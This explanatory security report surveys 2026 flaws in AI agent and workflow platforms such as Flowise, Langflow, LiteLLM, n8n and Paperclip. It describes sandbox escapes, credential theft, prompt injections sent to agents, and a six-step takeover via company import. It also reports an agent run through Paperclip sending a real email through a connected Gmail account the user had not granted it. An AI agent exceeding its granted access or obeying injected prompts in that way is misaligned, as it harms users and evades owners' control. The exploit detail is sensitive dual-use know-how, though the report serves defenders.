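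Flowise did check the model's code before running it, by comparing it with a blocklist, a list of forbidden expressions. Blocklists work badly for Python because there are usually many ways to write the same operation, and the list has to anticipate all of them. Code that passed the check ran in Pyodide, a version of Python built on web technology, which Flowise had not isolated from the rest of the server. The attacker's code therefore had the same rights as the service account Flowise runs under.

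The flaw affects versions up to 3.1.2, and version 3.1.3 fixed it. It scores 9.8, the same as the worst Langflow flaws, but adding a login would help less here because many companies build Flowise chatbots for customers, and those chatbots have to accept text from strangers. If a chatbot uses the CSV agent, any customer's question can influence the code that the model writes, so safety depends on what that code can access.

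A related flaw in Langflow, CVE-2026-110193, let a user with a limited account get the built-in assistant to produce a component that ran commands on the server. It was one of the less severe flaws in IBM's October bulletin, scoring 8.8 because the attacker needs that account.

### What attackers did once inside

Attackers in these cases mostly wanted keys or computing power. According to Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck, quoted in The Hacker News, the intruders in the August 30 attacks searched for OpenAI and Amazon cloud keys and the name of Langflow's superuser, read the file containing Langflow's secret key, and checked for remote-login access to the machine.

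They looked for the cloud keys in environment variables, which are settings the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Developers often put keys there to keep them out of the source code, where they might publish them by accident. But any code that runs inside the program can normally read its environment variables, so storing keys there gives no protection once an attacker can run code in Langflow.

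In August, Microsoft (2026) saw the same method in attacks on LiteLLM, the model gateway. The attackers' code read the gateway's environment and picked out the keys for model providers, the gateway's master key, and its database connection details. It then tried several ways of sending them out, in case the network blocked one.

Reiter and colleagues followed two intruders for weeks on decoys running real, vulnerable copies of Langflow. The first arrived on May 20, 2026, eight days after the decoy went online. Over the next ten days, the attacker installed remote-access software, scheduled a script to run every hour, and ran a program that collected credentials and sent them to an outside server in about 20 seconds. VulnCheck did not list the flaw the attacker used, CVE-2026-5027, as exploited until June 8. An owner could therefore have lost their keys up to 19 days before the listing.

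The second intruder wanted computing power. They got in on April 22 through CVE-2025-3248 and began mining cryptocurrency in late May. On June 10 they turned off the system's audit log, and on June 23 they used a second flaw, CVE-2026-0769, to install another program. They then used the machine to look for new targets and connected from it to another host. They had access for at least 64 days, but researchers were watching and did not intervene. A careful owner might have noticed much sooner, for instance from the load on the processor.

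VulnCheck's decoys recorded a total of more than 15,000 successful uses of three Langflow flaws. The company found only hundreds of vulnerable Langflow servers on the internet, so the figure must include many repeated attacks on the same decoys. It is a poor guide to the number of victims, but it shows that attackers are likely to find an unpatched server soon.

### What Wiz's decoys recorded in 90 days

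The cloud security company Wiz ran decoys for a wider range of AI software, including Langflow, Flowise, LiteLLM and Ollama. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* reports that attackers adapted their tools to each program. On LiteLLM, some extracted the master key from the running program's memory, because LiteLLM does not keep it in a file. On the Langflow decoy, an attacker hid a cryptocurrency miner in a folder with the same name as the settings folder of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An administrator could easily mistake such a folder for a normal part of an AI server.

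Some LiteLLM decoys still had the default master key. Attackers used it to ask the model behind the gateway for its name. Wiz thinks this helped them decide whether to steal the provider's key, run the model at the owner's expense, or move on.

Another group of attacks used LiteLLM's feature for testing new MCP servers before saving them. LiteLLM ran whatever command the test settings contained, much as AutoGen Studio did in the AutoJack attack. Attackers used this flaw, CVE-2026-42271, to start a miner, and their program sent back a valid reply so that the test appeared to succeed. Attackers don't need a login if they combine the flaw with CVE-2026-48710, a flaw in the web framework Starlette. Wiz notes that other researchers have linked the combination to the ransomware group Qilin.

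Attackers also sent prompts to Flowise, Open WebUI and other programs, hoping that an agent with access to a command line would obey. They could not see the agent's output, so they asked it to look up an internet address they controlled. A lookup showed that the command had run. Wiz inferred this from the commands on its decoys and did not capture the prompts.

Wiz gives no totals for attacks or attackers, so its data is good evidence of the methods used but not of how common each one is. Wiz advises owners to treat any AI server exposed to the internet without a login as already compromised. That is a sound rule for deciding when to replace keys, even if some of those servers have not yet been compromised.

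Sekoia, another security company, ran a decoy Flowise server. One attacker stole the server's stored credentials and then tried to misuse its AI agent.

### AI agents among the attackers

Some attackers now use AI agents. SecurityWeek reports on research by the cloud security company Sysdig into JadePuffer, an attacker who broke into an organisation's Langflow server through CVE-2025-3248. JadePuffer used a language model to explore the system and searched it for API keys and cloud credentials as part of a ransomware attack. According to posts about the case on Intruder's page, the agent tried more than 600 different payloads and once corrected and relaunched a failed one in 31 seconds. The agent's speed mattered only because the server's owner had not patched an ordinary flaw for which a fix had been available for more than a year.

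Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (November 5, 2026) described a campaign that used ARTEX, software that directs AI agents to carry out attacks. Attackers used it to search GitHub for application secrets, which are passwords that let a program log in to a company's systems. The agents then used these secrets to act inside the companies' accounts. The campaign did not begin with Langflow. A post on Intruder's page says that one attack went from the GitHub search to the theft of data from Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's service for storing keys and passwords, in five minutes.

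Four days later, other posts on the same page reported that VulnCheck's decoys had recorded an intruder breaking into Langflow through CVE-2025-3248 from an internet address used in this campaign. Several customers of one hosting company can use the same address, so the match does not prove that the same people carried out both attacks. The target was similar, though. According to the posts, the intruder sought the AI provider and cloud keys stored in Langflow and found a way to decrypt them.

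Langflow encrypts the keys that its users save, which helps if someone steals only the database. But each time a workflow uses a saved key, the server has to decrypt it with Langflow's own secret key, so an attacker who can run code on the server can usually read both. After a break-in, the owner therefore has to replace every saved key at its provider, as well as Langflow's secret key.

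## n8n: from building a workflow to controlling the server

n8n, like Langflow, runs code that its users write, and it was the most exposed product in the Censys count of July 2026. Attackers have had two main routes to full control of an n8n server. Someone with an ordinary account could write a piece of a workflow that escaped the sandbox in which the server evaluates it. Someone without an account could sometimes use a public web form to read the server's own files, and then log in as an administrator.

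### Roles, credentials and the encryption key

The owner and administrators of an n8n server manage its users and settings, while ordinary members build workflows out of nodes, n8n's equivalent of Langflow's components. Most of the flaws below require only permission to create or edit workflows, which an ordinary member usually has.

n8n stores the passwords, API keys and access tokens for connected services in its database, in encrypted form. Attias (2026), in *Ni8mare*, a report from the data security company Cyera, shows where a standard local installation keeps the encryption key. It is in a configuration file on the server's disk, and in a Docker installation the database is a file in the same folder.

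As in Langflow, the encryption gives little protection against someone who can read both files, and the server also relies on the key to sign login cookies.

### How an expression could take over the server

Users can type short pieces of JavaScript, called expressions, into a node's settings, for example to insert a customer's name from an earlier step into an email. The server evaluates each expression when the workflow runs, in a sandbox that is supposed to isolate it from the rest of the program.

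In *n8n RCE(s)*, fatihhcelik, the researcher who found the first of these flaws, describes three layers of protection. n8n replaced dangerous objects with harmless substitutes, searched the text of the expression for a forbidden word, then analysed the code's structure and checked the names in it against a blocklist.

CVE-2025-68613 bypassed all three defenses. A JavaScript function can refer to the object it belongs to, and if it belongs to none, that reference may point to the program's whole global environment. n8n's substitutes did not cover that case, so an expression could reach the real object representing the running n8n process and use it to run commands. The blocklist did not include the names the expression needed to do this.

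According to NVD, the flaw affects versions from 0.211.0 onwards, and the developers fixed it in 1.120.4, 1.121.1 and 1.122.0. The attacker's commands run with the privileges of the n8n process, which must be able to read the database and the key.

### Why the first repairs failed

The first fix made functions written in the reported way refer to an empty object and added three names to the blocklist. fatihhcelik bypassed it by generating the function while the expression ran and building the blocked names from fragments. The check detected names written out in ordinary quotation marks but missed the same names in another notation.

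The developers then sent every property name that n8n had not already verified to a second check at run time. This rule was better because it treated unfamiliar code as unsafe, but they applied it only to the usual ways of reading a property from an object. JavaScript has another syntax for the same operation, and n8n still allowed names it could not determine when code used that syntax. This bypass became part of CVE-2026-25049.

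Staicu (2026), of the security company Endor Labs, reported a different weakness under the same CVE number. The developers wrote the run-time check on the assumption that every property name would be text. They had declared this in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript that checks types when a program is built but not while it runs, so an attacker could avoid the check by supplying another type of value.

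Other features available to workflow editors had similar flaws. Rapid7's *Ni8mare and N8scape flaws among multiple critical vulnerabilities affecting n8n* (2026) lists several, and AhnLab's *N8n Security Update Advisory* adds two more.

| Flaw | What failed | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68613 | Expression sandbox | 1.120.4, 1.121.1, 1.122.0 |
| CVE-2026-21877 | Limits on writing files | 1.121.3 |
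| CVE-2025-68668 ("N8scape") | Python sandbox in the Code node | 2.0.0 |
| CVE-2025-68697 | File limits in the Code node's older JavaScript mode | 2.0.0 |
| CVE-2026-0863 | Python task runner | Releases after 1.123.14; 2.3.5, 2.4.2 |
| CVE-2026-1470 | Expression sandbox | 1.123.17, 2.4.5, 2.5.1 |
| CVE-2026-25049 | Expression sandbox | 1.123.17, 2.5.2 |

n8n's *Security Advisory* lists 1.123.17, 2.4.5 and 2.5.2 as the versions that fix later escapes from the expression sandbox. Staicu considers every 2.x release before 2.5.2 vulnerable to CVE-2026-25049, so 2.5.2 was safer than 2.4.5.

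The severity scores for these flaws do not rank them reliably. Rapid7 gives 8.8 for CVE-2025-68613 and 9.9 for N8scape, although both let anyone who can edit workflows run commands on the host. Under CVSS 3.1, counting damage to systems beyond n8n is enough to raise an 8.8 to a 9.9. The higher score seems fairer here, as it did for OpenClaw's pairing flaw.

### Permission to edit is permission to run code

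n8n also includes a node called Execute Command, which runs any command the user types. On a server that offers this node to ordinary members, they can run commands without escaping a sandbox, and the flaws in the table give them little that is new. The flaws matter more where the owner has withheld the node, or where several departments share a server and rely on roles to keep their accounts apart.

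n8n's advice to owners who could not upgrade immediately was to let only "fully trusted users" create and edit workflows, and to restrict what the n8n process could do on the machine and the network. NVD warns that these measures do not remove the risk completely. The first one amounts to treating every editor as someone who may run code on the server. Owners should assume this of any workflow builder, unless the code runs somewhere that cannot reach the database, the key or other users' credentials.

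The developers have partly separated building a workflow from controlling the server. n8n can hand code from the Code node to a task runner, a separate component that executes it, and CVE-2025-68697 affects only servers that use the older method. But CVE-2026-0863 was an escape from the Python task runner. A separate component limits the damage from a sandbox mistake only if the operating system also denies the component access to n8n's files.

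### CVE-2026-21858: from a web form to an administrator's session

Cyera published the second route on January 7, 2026, and called it Ni8mare. It started with n8n's forms, which let outsiders send information, such as job applications, to a company's workflow.

A request to a web server normally includes a Content-Type header, which gives the format of the data. When the header indicated a file upload, n8n used a parser that saved the file under a random name in a temporary folder and recorded its location in a list. For other formats, n8n used a general parser that stored whatever fields the sender supplied, even one with the same name as the list of uploaded files.

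The code for forms used this list without checking which parser had produced it. An attacker could therefore declare a different format and supply a list that pointed to a file already on the server. n8n copied that file into the workflow as if the attacker had uploaded it.

The attacker still needed a way to get the contents back. In Attias's demonstration, a company had built an internal knowledge base with n8n, where employees added documents through a form and asked questions about them in a chat. Attias used the form to load n8n's own database into the knowledge base, then asked the chat for the administrator's user ID, email address and hashed password (a scrambled form from which the original is hard to recover). Attias loaded the configuration file the same way and asked for the key.

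These were everything needed to make an administrator's login cookie. n8n's cookie contains the user's ID and a short hash calculated from the email address and the hashed password stored in the database, so the attacker does not need the original password. n8n signs the cookie with a secret unique to the installation. Without needing another flaw, Attias made a valid cookie, opened n8n as the administrator, and created a workflow with the Execute Command node.

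### Why "read only" access was enough

Reading files through this flaw let an attacker gain an administrator's power to change workflows and run commands, because the files contained the information n8n uses to identify visitors. A flaw that only reveals files does not normally let an attacker change anything.

An attacker who wanted only the saved credentials would not have needed to log in. With copies of the database and the key, they could have decrypted the credentials on their own computer and used them to access the connected services.

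The severity score reflects this. OSV's *GHSA-v4pr-fm98-w9pg* (2026) gives the flaw the maximum score of 10.0 and counts a serious loss of integrity as well as confidentiality, although its title mentions only file access. A flaw that only exposed files would score 7.5. OSV's *GHSA-gfvg-qv54-r4pc* (2026) describes another n8n flaw, which let workflow editors read files on the host. Its score of 9.4 under CVSS 4.0 also assumes that an attacker could alter data and interrupt the service.

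n8n already had a protection against this kind of theft. According to Rapid7, it blocks workflows from reading or writing its own folder by default. The form code evidently copied files without going through that restriction, since Attias's demonstration took both files from the protected folder.

Keeping the database on another machine would have made the attack harder, because the user records would not have been in a local file. It might not have stopped the attack, since n8n would still have needed a database password, possibly stored in a file the attacker could read. Moving the key to a separate service would keep it from an attacker who could only read files, but one who could run code as n8n could still use the service to decrypt data.

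### The conditions an attacker needed

Sources disagree about which servers were open to attack. According to n8n (2026), a server was affected only if it had an active workflow that began with a form submission and ended with a form page returning a file. *The Ni8mare Test* (King, 2026), from the security-testing company Horizon3.ai, states the conditions more broadly. It says that an attacker needed a form they could reach without logging in and some way to retrieve the file, but that the form did not have to accept uploads.

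King's description is a better guide than n8n's conditions. Attias retrieved the files through a chat, so an owner with the same setup could have read those conditions and wrongly concluded that the server was safe. n8n also offered a workflow that searched a server for vulnerable forms, but upgrading was more dependable than trying to recognise every way a file might leave a workflow.

King found no vulnerable configurations among Horizon3.ai's customers, even those running old versions, and argued that most companies did not need to make the flaw a top priority. The finding is reasonable evidence that the necessary workflows were uncommon. But companies that pay for security testing may be more careful than most, and a stranger could take complete control of any server with a suitable form.

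### How many servers were at risk

The published estimates range from 26,512 to more than 105,000. Cybersecurity Dive reported the largest, which comes from the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the internet for vulnerable systems. TechRadar's *Thousands of n8n instances under threat from top security issue* gives a later, lower Shadowserver count.

| Source | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
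| Attias | About 100,000 servers | None given |
| Censys | 26,512 hosts | Software version below 1.121.0 |
| Shadowserver, in Cybersecurity Dive | Over 105,000 of more than 230,000 instances | Internet scan |
| Shadowserver, in TechRadar | Almost 60,000 instances | Later internet scan |

These figures include servers whether or not they had a suitable workflow, so they are all upper estimates of how many an attacker could have taken over through this flaw. Differences in scanning methods probably explain much of the gap between the Censys and Shadowserver figures. For instance, the Censys search finds only servers whose version it can read.

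King tried to get closer to the real number by searching Shodan, which found about 70,000 n8n servers, only 76 of them showing n8n's chat component. The figure of 76 is too low to use as a total because a chat is only one way to retrieve a file, and Shodan looks mainly at a server's front page, so it misses chats at other addresses.

### n8n's response

Attias reported the flaw on November 9, 2025. n8n acknowledged it the next day and released the fix in version 1.121.0 on November 18. According to Miggo, the fix made n8n verify the declared format in the code for forms, and also in the code for chats and general webhooks, which are web addresses that start a workflow when they receive a message. The developers repaired these neighbouring routes at the same time, which OpenClaw's and Langflow's developers often failed to do.

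n8n did not announce the flaw until January, 50 days after the release. It explained that it had wanted to give customers time to upgrade and to reduce the risk of widespread attacks. The delay kept the details away from most attackers, but it also meant that owners had no particular reason to treat the November release as urgent. Shadowserver's first count suggests that about 46 percent of n8n instances were still vulnerable when the news came out. n8n upgraded its cloud customers itself.

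Both Attias and n8n told owners to install version 1.121.0 or later, but 1.121.0 still had two other flaws, CVE-2025-68613 and CVE-2026-21877. Owners needed at least 1.121.3 to fix all three. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (2026) covered the three flaws together because attackers could combine them.

As with Langflow, owners who suspected a break-in also had to replace the saved credentials. An attacker who had copied both files could probably keep forging cookies after an upgrade, until the owner changed the key or the users' passwords.

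### Evidence of attacks

On the day Cyera published its findings, security researcher Valentin Lobstein released a program that combined the form flaw with CVE-2025-68613. VulnCheck listed the form flaw as exploited two days later. Baines's *n8n Should Have More Than One CISA KEV Entry* reports attacks on VulnCheck's decoys and daily attempts recorded by Shadowserver and GreyNoise. This activity shows that attackers were trying to exploit the flaw, but not how often they found a server with the workflow they needed.

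CISA added CVE-2025-68613 to its catalogue of exploited flaws on March 11, 2026, but not CVE-2026-21858. Baines calls this misleading because owners may postpone fixing CVE-2025-68613, which requires a login, even though attackers can use CVE-2026-21858 to get one. Baines also cites reports that link attacks on CVE-2025-68613 to MuddyWater, an Iranian state-sponsored group, and argues that attackers who scan many servers are unlikely to have a valid login for each.

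The public evidence for attacks on the expression sandbox is weaker than the CISA listing suggests. *Zerobot Malware Targets n8n Automation Platform* (Lefton, 2026) describes the first reported attempts, which a botnet made in January against decoys run by the internet company Akamai. CISA linked to this post in the flaw's record. However, the example in the post is a request to run a workflow with the Execute Command node, and it contains no expression designed to escape the sandbox. Such a request needs access to n8n but no flaw in how n8n evaluates expressions.

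In March, VulnCheck still found more than 14,000 exposed servers vulnerable to CVE-2025-68613. Hinton reports from the Censys study that by July the median exposed server was 103 releases, or about four months, behind the latest version. n8n was publishing almost one release a day, and researchers disclosed more than 80 n8n flaws in about nine months, so even an owner who had upgraded after the January news could soon miss another important fix.

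### Flaws from the second half of 2026

By mid-August there was another escape from the expression sandbox, CVE-2026-72765. Rapid7 explains that a user who could edit workflows could get past the checks by using a shorter way of writing a JavaScript function. The developers fixed it in versions 2.31.5 and 2.32.1. After several repairs, the checks still depended on the developers anticipating each form that harmful code could take.

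The same releases fixed a flaw in the Send Email node that resembled Ni8mare. According to GitLab, the software that prepared the email could interpret a visitor's text as a file path and reveal the file's contents. An attacker needed an active workflow that accepted messages without a login and put the visitor's text directly into an email's body. Version 1.123.67 also includes the fix, for owners still on the 1.x series.

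Another flaw, CVE-2026-72772, let attackers take over accounts without reading files or escaping a sandbox. n8n can accept logins from another application, which sends a signed token containing the user's email address. Torres (2026) explains in *Exploited vulnerability* that n8n did not check whether that application had verified the address. Someone who obtained a token with an administrator's address could log in as that administrator. The flaw affects only servers where the owner has turned on this feature and registered a trusted key. Versions 2.31.5 and 2.32.1 fixed it. VulnCheck listed it as exploited in December.

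Owners may need to update beyond those versions. K-Pulse 360's *Bulletin de sécurité n8n AV26-1160 alerte* (2026) reports that the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security issued another bulletin on n8n in November.

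## Paperclip: default settings in software that manages teams of agents

Paperclip is an open-source program for running what its developers call "zero-human companies". It manages other agent programs, including Claude Code and OpenClaw. It gives each agent a role, tasks and a budget, and starts it when there is work to do. Anyone who controls Paperclip can therefore direct every agent under it. In August 2026 Oasis Security described three flaws that let outsiders take that control or read data. A month later the news site Implicator tested a working installation and found other problems, in settings that worked as the developers intended.

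### How Paperclip runs a company

One Paperclip server can hold several companies, each with its own agents and tasks. The first agent in a company is always its chief executive, and the human owner acts as the board. Paperclip's *Agents* explains that agents work in short bursts called heartbeats. A schedule, a new task, a mention or the owner wakes an agent, which works and then exits.

An adapter connects each agent to the program that does its work. The Claude Code adapter starts Claude Code on the same machine as Paperclip. OpenClaw agents run in their own installation, often elsewhere, and hold a key that lets them call Paperclip. The process adapter runs whatever command the agent's configuration contains. In *Breaking the Paperclip*, a technical report from Oasis Security, Layani concludes that anyone who can add an agent that uses this adapter and wake it can run code with the rights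 of the account running Paperclip.

### Two deployment modes

Paperclip's *Deployment Modes* describes two modes that an owner chooses between at installation. In local_trusted mode, the default, the server normally listens only on loopback and requires no login. It treats every request as coming from an instance administrator, the role that controls the whole server. Authenticated mode requires a login and is for owners who want to reach Paperclip from other devices, over a private network or the internet. The private version listens on all the machine's network addresses, so a firewall or VPN has to keep strangers out.

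In the versions that Layani tested, an outsider could get commands to run in either mode without an account from the owner.

| Flaw | Mode | What an attacker needed | Result | Score | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-41679 | authenticated | A server they could reach, with open registration | Commands on the server | 10.0 | 2026.416.0 |
| GHSA-xfqj-r5qw-8g4j | authenticated | A server they could reach | Exposed data | 8.3 | 2026.416.0 |
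| GHSA-x8hx-rhr2-9rf7 | local_trusted | An owner who opened a malicious web page | Commands on the owner's machine | 9.6 | 0.3.1 |

### From the sign-up page to a command on the server

CVE-2026-41679 let a stranger turn a new account into control of the server:

1. The visitor registers. Paperclip left registration open by default and did not verify email addresses.
2. The visitor requests a key for Paperclip's command-line program, which requires no login.
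3. The visitor logs in with the new account and approves their own request. The key now works with the permissions of a board user.
4. The visitor uses the key to import a company from a file. The file defines an agent with the process adapter and a command of the visitor's choice.
5. Paperclip makes the visitor a member of the new company, and members may wake its agents.
6. The visitor wakes the agent, and the server runs the command.

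The fourth step should have failed, because importing a company also creates one and fills it with agents, and Paperclip let only instance administrators create a company directly. But it let any board user import one. The developers evidently thought of importing as moving data. In a shorter article with the same title, Layani (2026) compares the imported file to a Dockerfile, the list of instructions for building a container, because both determine what code runs.

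The intruder gained the rights of the service account, which could include access to source code, credentials on the machine, secrets passed to agents, and internal services that the server could reach. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-41679* gives the flaw the maximum score of 10.0 and assumes that an attacker needs no login, which is fair because anyone could create an account. Closing registration would have kept out most strangers, since an attacker would then have needed an existing account, but it would have lowered the score only to 9.9.

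In version 2026.416.0, only an instance administrator can import a new company, and importing into an existing company requires access to that company. Registration stayed open, and the fixes Layani lists do not include a second approver for keys. On an upgraded server with default settings, a stranger could still obtain a board user's key, so any other route that requires only such a key needs the same scrutiny.

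The flaw was public long before August. GitLab's *CVE-2026-41679* (2026) dates the advisory to April 10 and describes the attack as six calls to Paperclip's programming interface. The fix came out on or about April 16, judging by its release number, which Paperclip bases on the date. Attackers may therefore have had the description for six days before owners could install the fix.

### Data available without a login

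Authenticated mode also exposed some information to visitors who had not registered. When a request arrived without a login, Paperclip marked it as having no user and passed it on. Each route was responsible for rejecting such requests, and several lacked the check to do so.

One route returned the tasks linked to an agent's run without checking whether the caller had access to the company. The caller needed the run's identifier, however, so a stranger could not use the route to list every task. Other routes revealed the instructions agents follow to call Paperclip, as well as the server's version, deployment mode and enabled features. These details could help an attacker identify servers vulnerable to the import flaw.

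GitLab's *GHSA-xfqj-r5qw-8g4j* (2026), a copy of the April advisory, adds that some of the open routes allowed callers to change data. Layani's later account describes only ways to read it. Version 2026.416.0 closed the routes and reduced what the server reveals about itself to visitors. Requiring a login everywhere except on a short list of public routes would be safer, because a forgotten check would lock people out instead of letting them in.

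### A web page that acts as the administrator

An attacker could exploit the flaw in local_trusted mode through DNS rebinding, the technique that later worked against NemoClaw. In Layani's demonstration, the attacker's server delivered a page and then went offline, so the browser retried the same host name at 127.0.0.1 and reached Paperclip on the visitor's computer.

Paperclip accepted requests addressed to any host name and treated them as the administrator's, so the page could import a company and wake its agent without an account or key. The fix makes Paperclip reject unfamiliar host names in this mode. The developers also restricted which adapters some imports may use.

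It is unclear which version fixed the flaws. Layani's report and *Paperclip AI Flaws Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Commands* (Mascellino, 2026) both give 0.3.1, but Layani also writes that the protection for local mode came after 2026.416.0. A scanner that checks for 0.3.1 or later would report every release numbered by date as safe, because those numbers are all higher. Owners can avoid this uncertainty by installing a much later release, such as 2026.1117.0 from November.

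### Other routes to a command

Most of Paperclip's other advisories from April also involve the server running text that someone else supplied, though none involve self-registration or self-approved keys. OSV's *CVE-2026-41208* describes how an agent could edit its own configuration, including a command that the server ran when it prepared the agent's workspace. Anyone who obtained the agent's key or manipulated the agent could use this to gain access to the server. The flaw mattered most for agents in a sandbox or on another machine, because an unrestricted agent on the same machine could already run commands there.

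A similar field held a command for cleaning up a workspace. GitLab reports that an attacker could change this command and have the server run it, without logging in if the server was in local_trusted mode. The reporter demonstrated the flaw on Windows 11 by opening the calculator and collecting system details. OSV's *GHSA-w8hx-hqjv-vjcq* (2026) describes a malicious skill that could run commands and expose the server's API keys, database credentials and login-signing secrets. Version 2026.416.0 fixed the skill flaw and the self-editing flaw. CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2026/VULN400* (2026), from the French research network's emergency team, lists the clean-up flaw as affecting earlier versions.

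### What Implicator found in the defaults

Implicator tested Paperclip in September 2026 with no intruder involved. It reported that agents could create more agents until the owner turned on an approval setting, that Claude Code agents started with permission prompts off, and that Paperclip recorded $5.00 of use as zero against a $1.00 cap.

Paperclip's documentation contradicts itself on whether an agent needs approval to create another agent. Paperclip's *Approvals* says the agent has to submit a request. But Paperclip's *Handle board approvals for hires* tells owners to turn on "Require board approval for new hires" and warns that without it, agents' hires "go through immediately". *Approvals* probably describes the default from before a change in April. The release notes in NewReleases' *github paperclipai/paperclip v2026.428.0* advise owners to set the policy explicitly if they want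 new companies to "keep requiring" approval.

Requiring approval lets the owner control the size of the team and check which program a new agent would run and where, because an agent's request to hire another includes the new agent's adapter and working folder. With the setting off, a prompt injection that steers one agent could make it create a second, which may keep running after the owner has dealt with the first.

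Claude Code normally asks the user for permission before certain actions, such as running a command. According to Paperclip's *Claude Code*, the setting that skips these prompts is on by default because Paperclip runs Claude Code with nobody at the keyboard. An older page, Paperclip's *claude local*, marked the setting as "dev only". Paperclip also skips permission prompts by default for OpenCode, another coding agent.

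There is a valid reason to turn prompts off, since an agent that waits overnight for an answer gets nothing done. But the software can deny unanswered requests instead of allowing every action. One of Paperclip's two ways of running Claude Code has a separate setting for requests that nobody is there to answer, and it denies them by default. An agent with prompts on would fail at some tasks, but many owners would accept that on a machine that holds their passwords. Owners who leave prompts off can run the agent in a sandbox instead.

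### Why a $1.00 cap did not stop $5.00 of use

Paperclip issues a warning when an agent's recorded spending reaches 80 percent of its cap and pauses the agent at 100 percent. In Implicator's test, usage reached 500 percent of the cap, but the recorded spending was zero, so it never reached either threshold.

Paperclip's *Costs* says that "an agent won't spend a cent beyond what you allow", but the company's product page, *Set a budget for every agent. Get a receipt for every run*, states that runs paid for through a Claude or ChatGPT subscription count as $0 because the provider does not charge for each call. This most likely explains Implicator's result. If so, the $5.00 was the value of the work, not an extra bill, although the work still used up part of the subscription's allowance. If the agent was using a paid API key, the zero would be an accounting error.

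Spending can also exceed a cap even when Paperclip records costs correctly, because it adds a run's cost to the total only after the run finishes. In the company's example, an agent with a $50 cap has spent $47 and then finishes a $6 run, which brings the total to $53. Several agents working at once could overshoot by more.

The budget matters for security because it can stop an agent that is stuck in a loop or under someone else's influence, but it has no effect when the agent runs on a subscription. By default, Claude Code agents still stop after 300 steps in one run, but the next heartbeat starts another run. A new agent also has no individual budget cap at first, since Paperclip's *Hire Your First Agent* tells owners to set the budget after creating the agent. The same guide describes a safer default, which keeps a new agent's heartbeat off until the owner enables it.

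A cap on model costs also does not limit what an agent buys. Paperclip's *Require board approval before an agent spends money* explains how to make an agent ask first, but the agent decides whether an action exceeds the policy, so a manipulated agent may decide that a purchase doesn't need approval.

### How far one test can be generalised

Implicator tested only one installation, but that is enough to establish a default, which is the same in every fresh copy of a given version. Paperclip's documentation also supports the findings on permission prompts and approvals. The approval finding cannot be applied to every existing company, because Paperclip keeps each company's stored setting, and those created before the April change may still require approval. The budget finding holds only for agents that pay in the same way as in the test.

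Paperclip's product page does not mention the test, but it acknowledges the zero for subscriptions and the risk of overshooting. Its comparison with other products is dated November 23, 2026, so the behaviour apparently remained two months after the test. A release in August had let agents ask permission for a specific action. This helps when an agent asks, but it does not turn the permission prompts back on.

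### What an upgrade leaves in place

Installing version 2026.416.0 fixed the import flaw, whether or not the owner understood it. But each owner has to decide how to set the defaults, and a scanner that looks for old versions will not flag them. An upgrade can also loosen a default. The April 28 release, less than two weeks after 2026.416.0, apparently turned off approval for new agents in new companies.

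That change also weakened one of the protections against malicious imports. Layani reports that Paperclip now sends imported agents for approval "when required", which depends on the company's setting. According to Paperclip's guide to approvals, imported companies bring their own setting, and owners should check it after the import. The file that defines the agents can therefore determine whether anyone reviews later hires.

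Developers can fix a bad default, as Langflow's did when they turned off automatic login in version 1.13.0, but they tend to treat defaults as a matter of convenience until someone reports harm. One Paperclip user reported such harm in an advisory that GitLab reproduced. The user had connected Gmail to ChatGPT, not to Paperclip, but an agent that Paperclip ran through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, used that connection to send a real email from the account. After the user stepped in to stop it, follow-up messages retracting the first email also went out.

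The user blamed both the inherited connection and "dangerous-by-default runtime settings". GCVE's *GHSA-gqqj-85qm-8qhf* lists remedies that include blocking outgoing messages unless the owner allows them, and no longer bypassing Codex's approvals and sandbox by default. Upgrading would help only if the developers adopted such changes. Until then, an owner can disconnect Gmail from ChatGPT or run the agent under an OpenAI account with no connected services.

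## Mage AI and kagent: default rights over a whole Kubernetes cluster

Paperclip's defaults mainly endanger the machine it runs on and the accounts its agents can use, but on Kubernetes an insecure default can give a stranger control of a whole cluster of servers. On May 14, 2026, Microsoft published a report on AI software that companies had put online with weak or missing logins. Its most serious examples were Mage AI, a tool for building data pipelines, and the agent framework kagent.

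### Service accounts and roles

Kubernetes runs programs in pods, units of one or more containers. Administrators can divide a cluster into namespaces, such as one per team. People and programs control the cluster by sending requests to its API server, which checks each request against the sender's permissions. A pod's identity is its service account. According to the training site Panaversity, the pod presents the account's token when it makes a request.

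Administrators grant permissions with a role, which lists allowed actions such as reading pods, and a role binding, which connects the role to an account. According to Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization*, a Role covers one namespace, while a ClusterRole can cover the whole cluster. Kubernetes includes a ClusterRole called cluster-admin that permits everything.

The API server identifies the sender of a request by its token, which doesn't show who caused the program to send it. Anyone who can make a program in a pod send requests can therefore use that pod's rights. Many owners install such programs with a Helm chart, a package of ready-made settings, so the chart's developers often decide how broad those rights are.

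### Mage AI: a shell without a login

Microsoft found that Mage AI's official Helm chart put the program on an internet-facing address with its login turned off. The chart also gave the service account roles that amounted to cluster-admin. Mage's web interface can run shell commands, so anyone who found the page could run them inside the container and use the service account to control the cluster. This required no flaw in the code. Microsoft calls the combination of public exposure and a weak or missing login an "exploitable misconfiguration". Attackers were exploiting this one on real installations, although Microsoft does not say how many.

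Aden Yap and Ali Radzali, researchers at the security company BAE Systems, had reported the missing login two years earlier. According to VulDB's *Mage AI Mage AI Framwork 0.9.75 Insecure Default Initialization of Resource* (2025), they told Mage's developers on May 6, 2024, and asked them to turn authentication on by default. The developers did not accept the missing login as a vulnerability, and the researchers went public in February 2025. The refusal came after seven months of follow-ups, and the flaw's existence was "still doubted", according to the official record reproduced in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-2129* (2025).

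The severity scores gave owners little reason to act quickly. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-2129* (2025) lists a CVSS 3.1 score of 5.6, which assumes a difficult attack with minor damage. The researchers gave 9.8, but the details they listed with it describe an attack from a neighbouring network that only interrupts service, which would score 6.5. Neither set of assumptions fits what Microsoft saw. That would score 9.8, the same as the worst Langflow flaws, or 10.0 if the damage to the rest of the cluster is counted.

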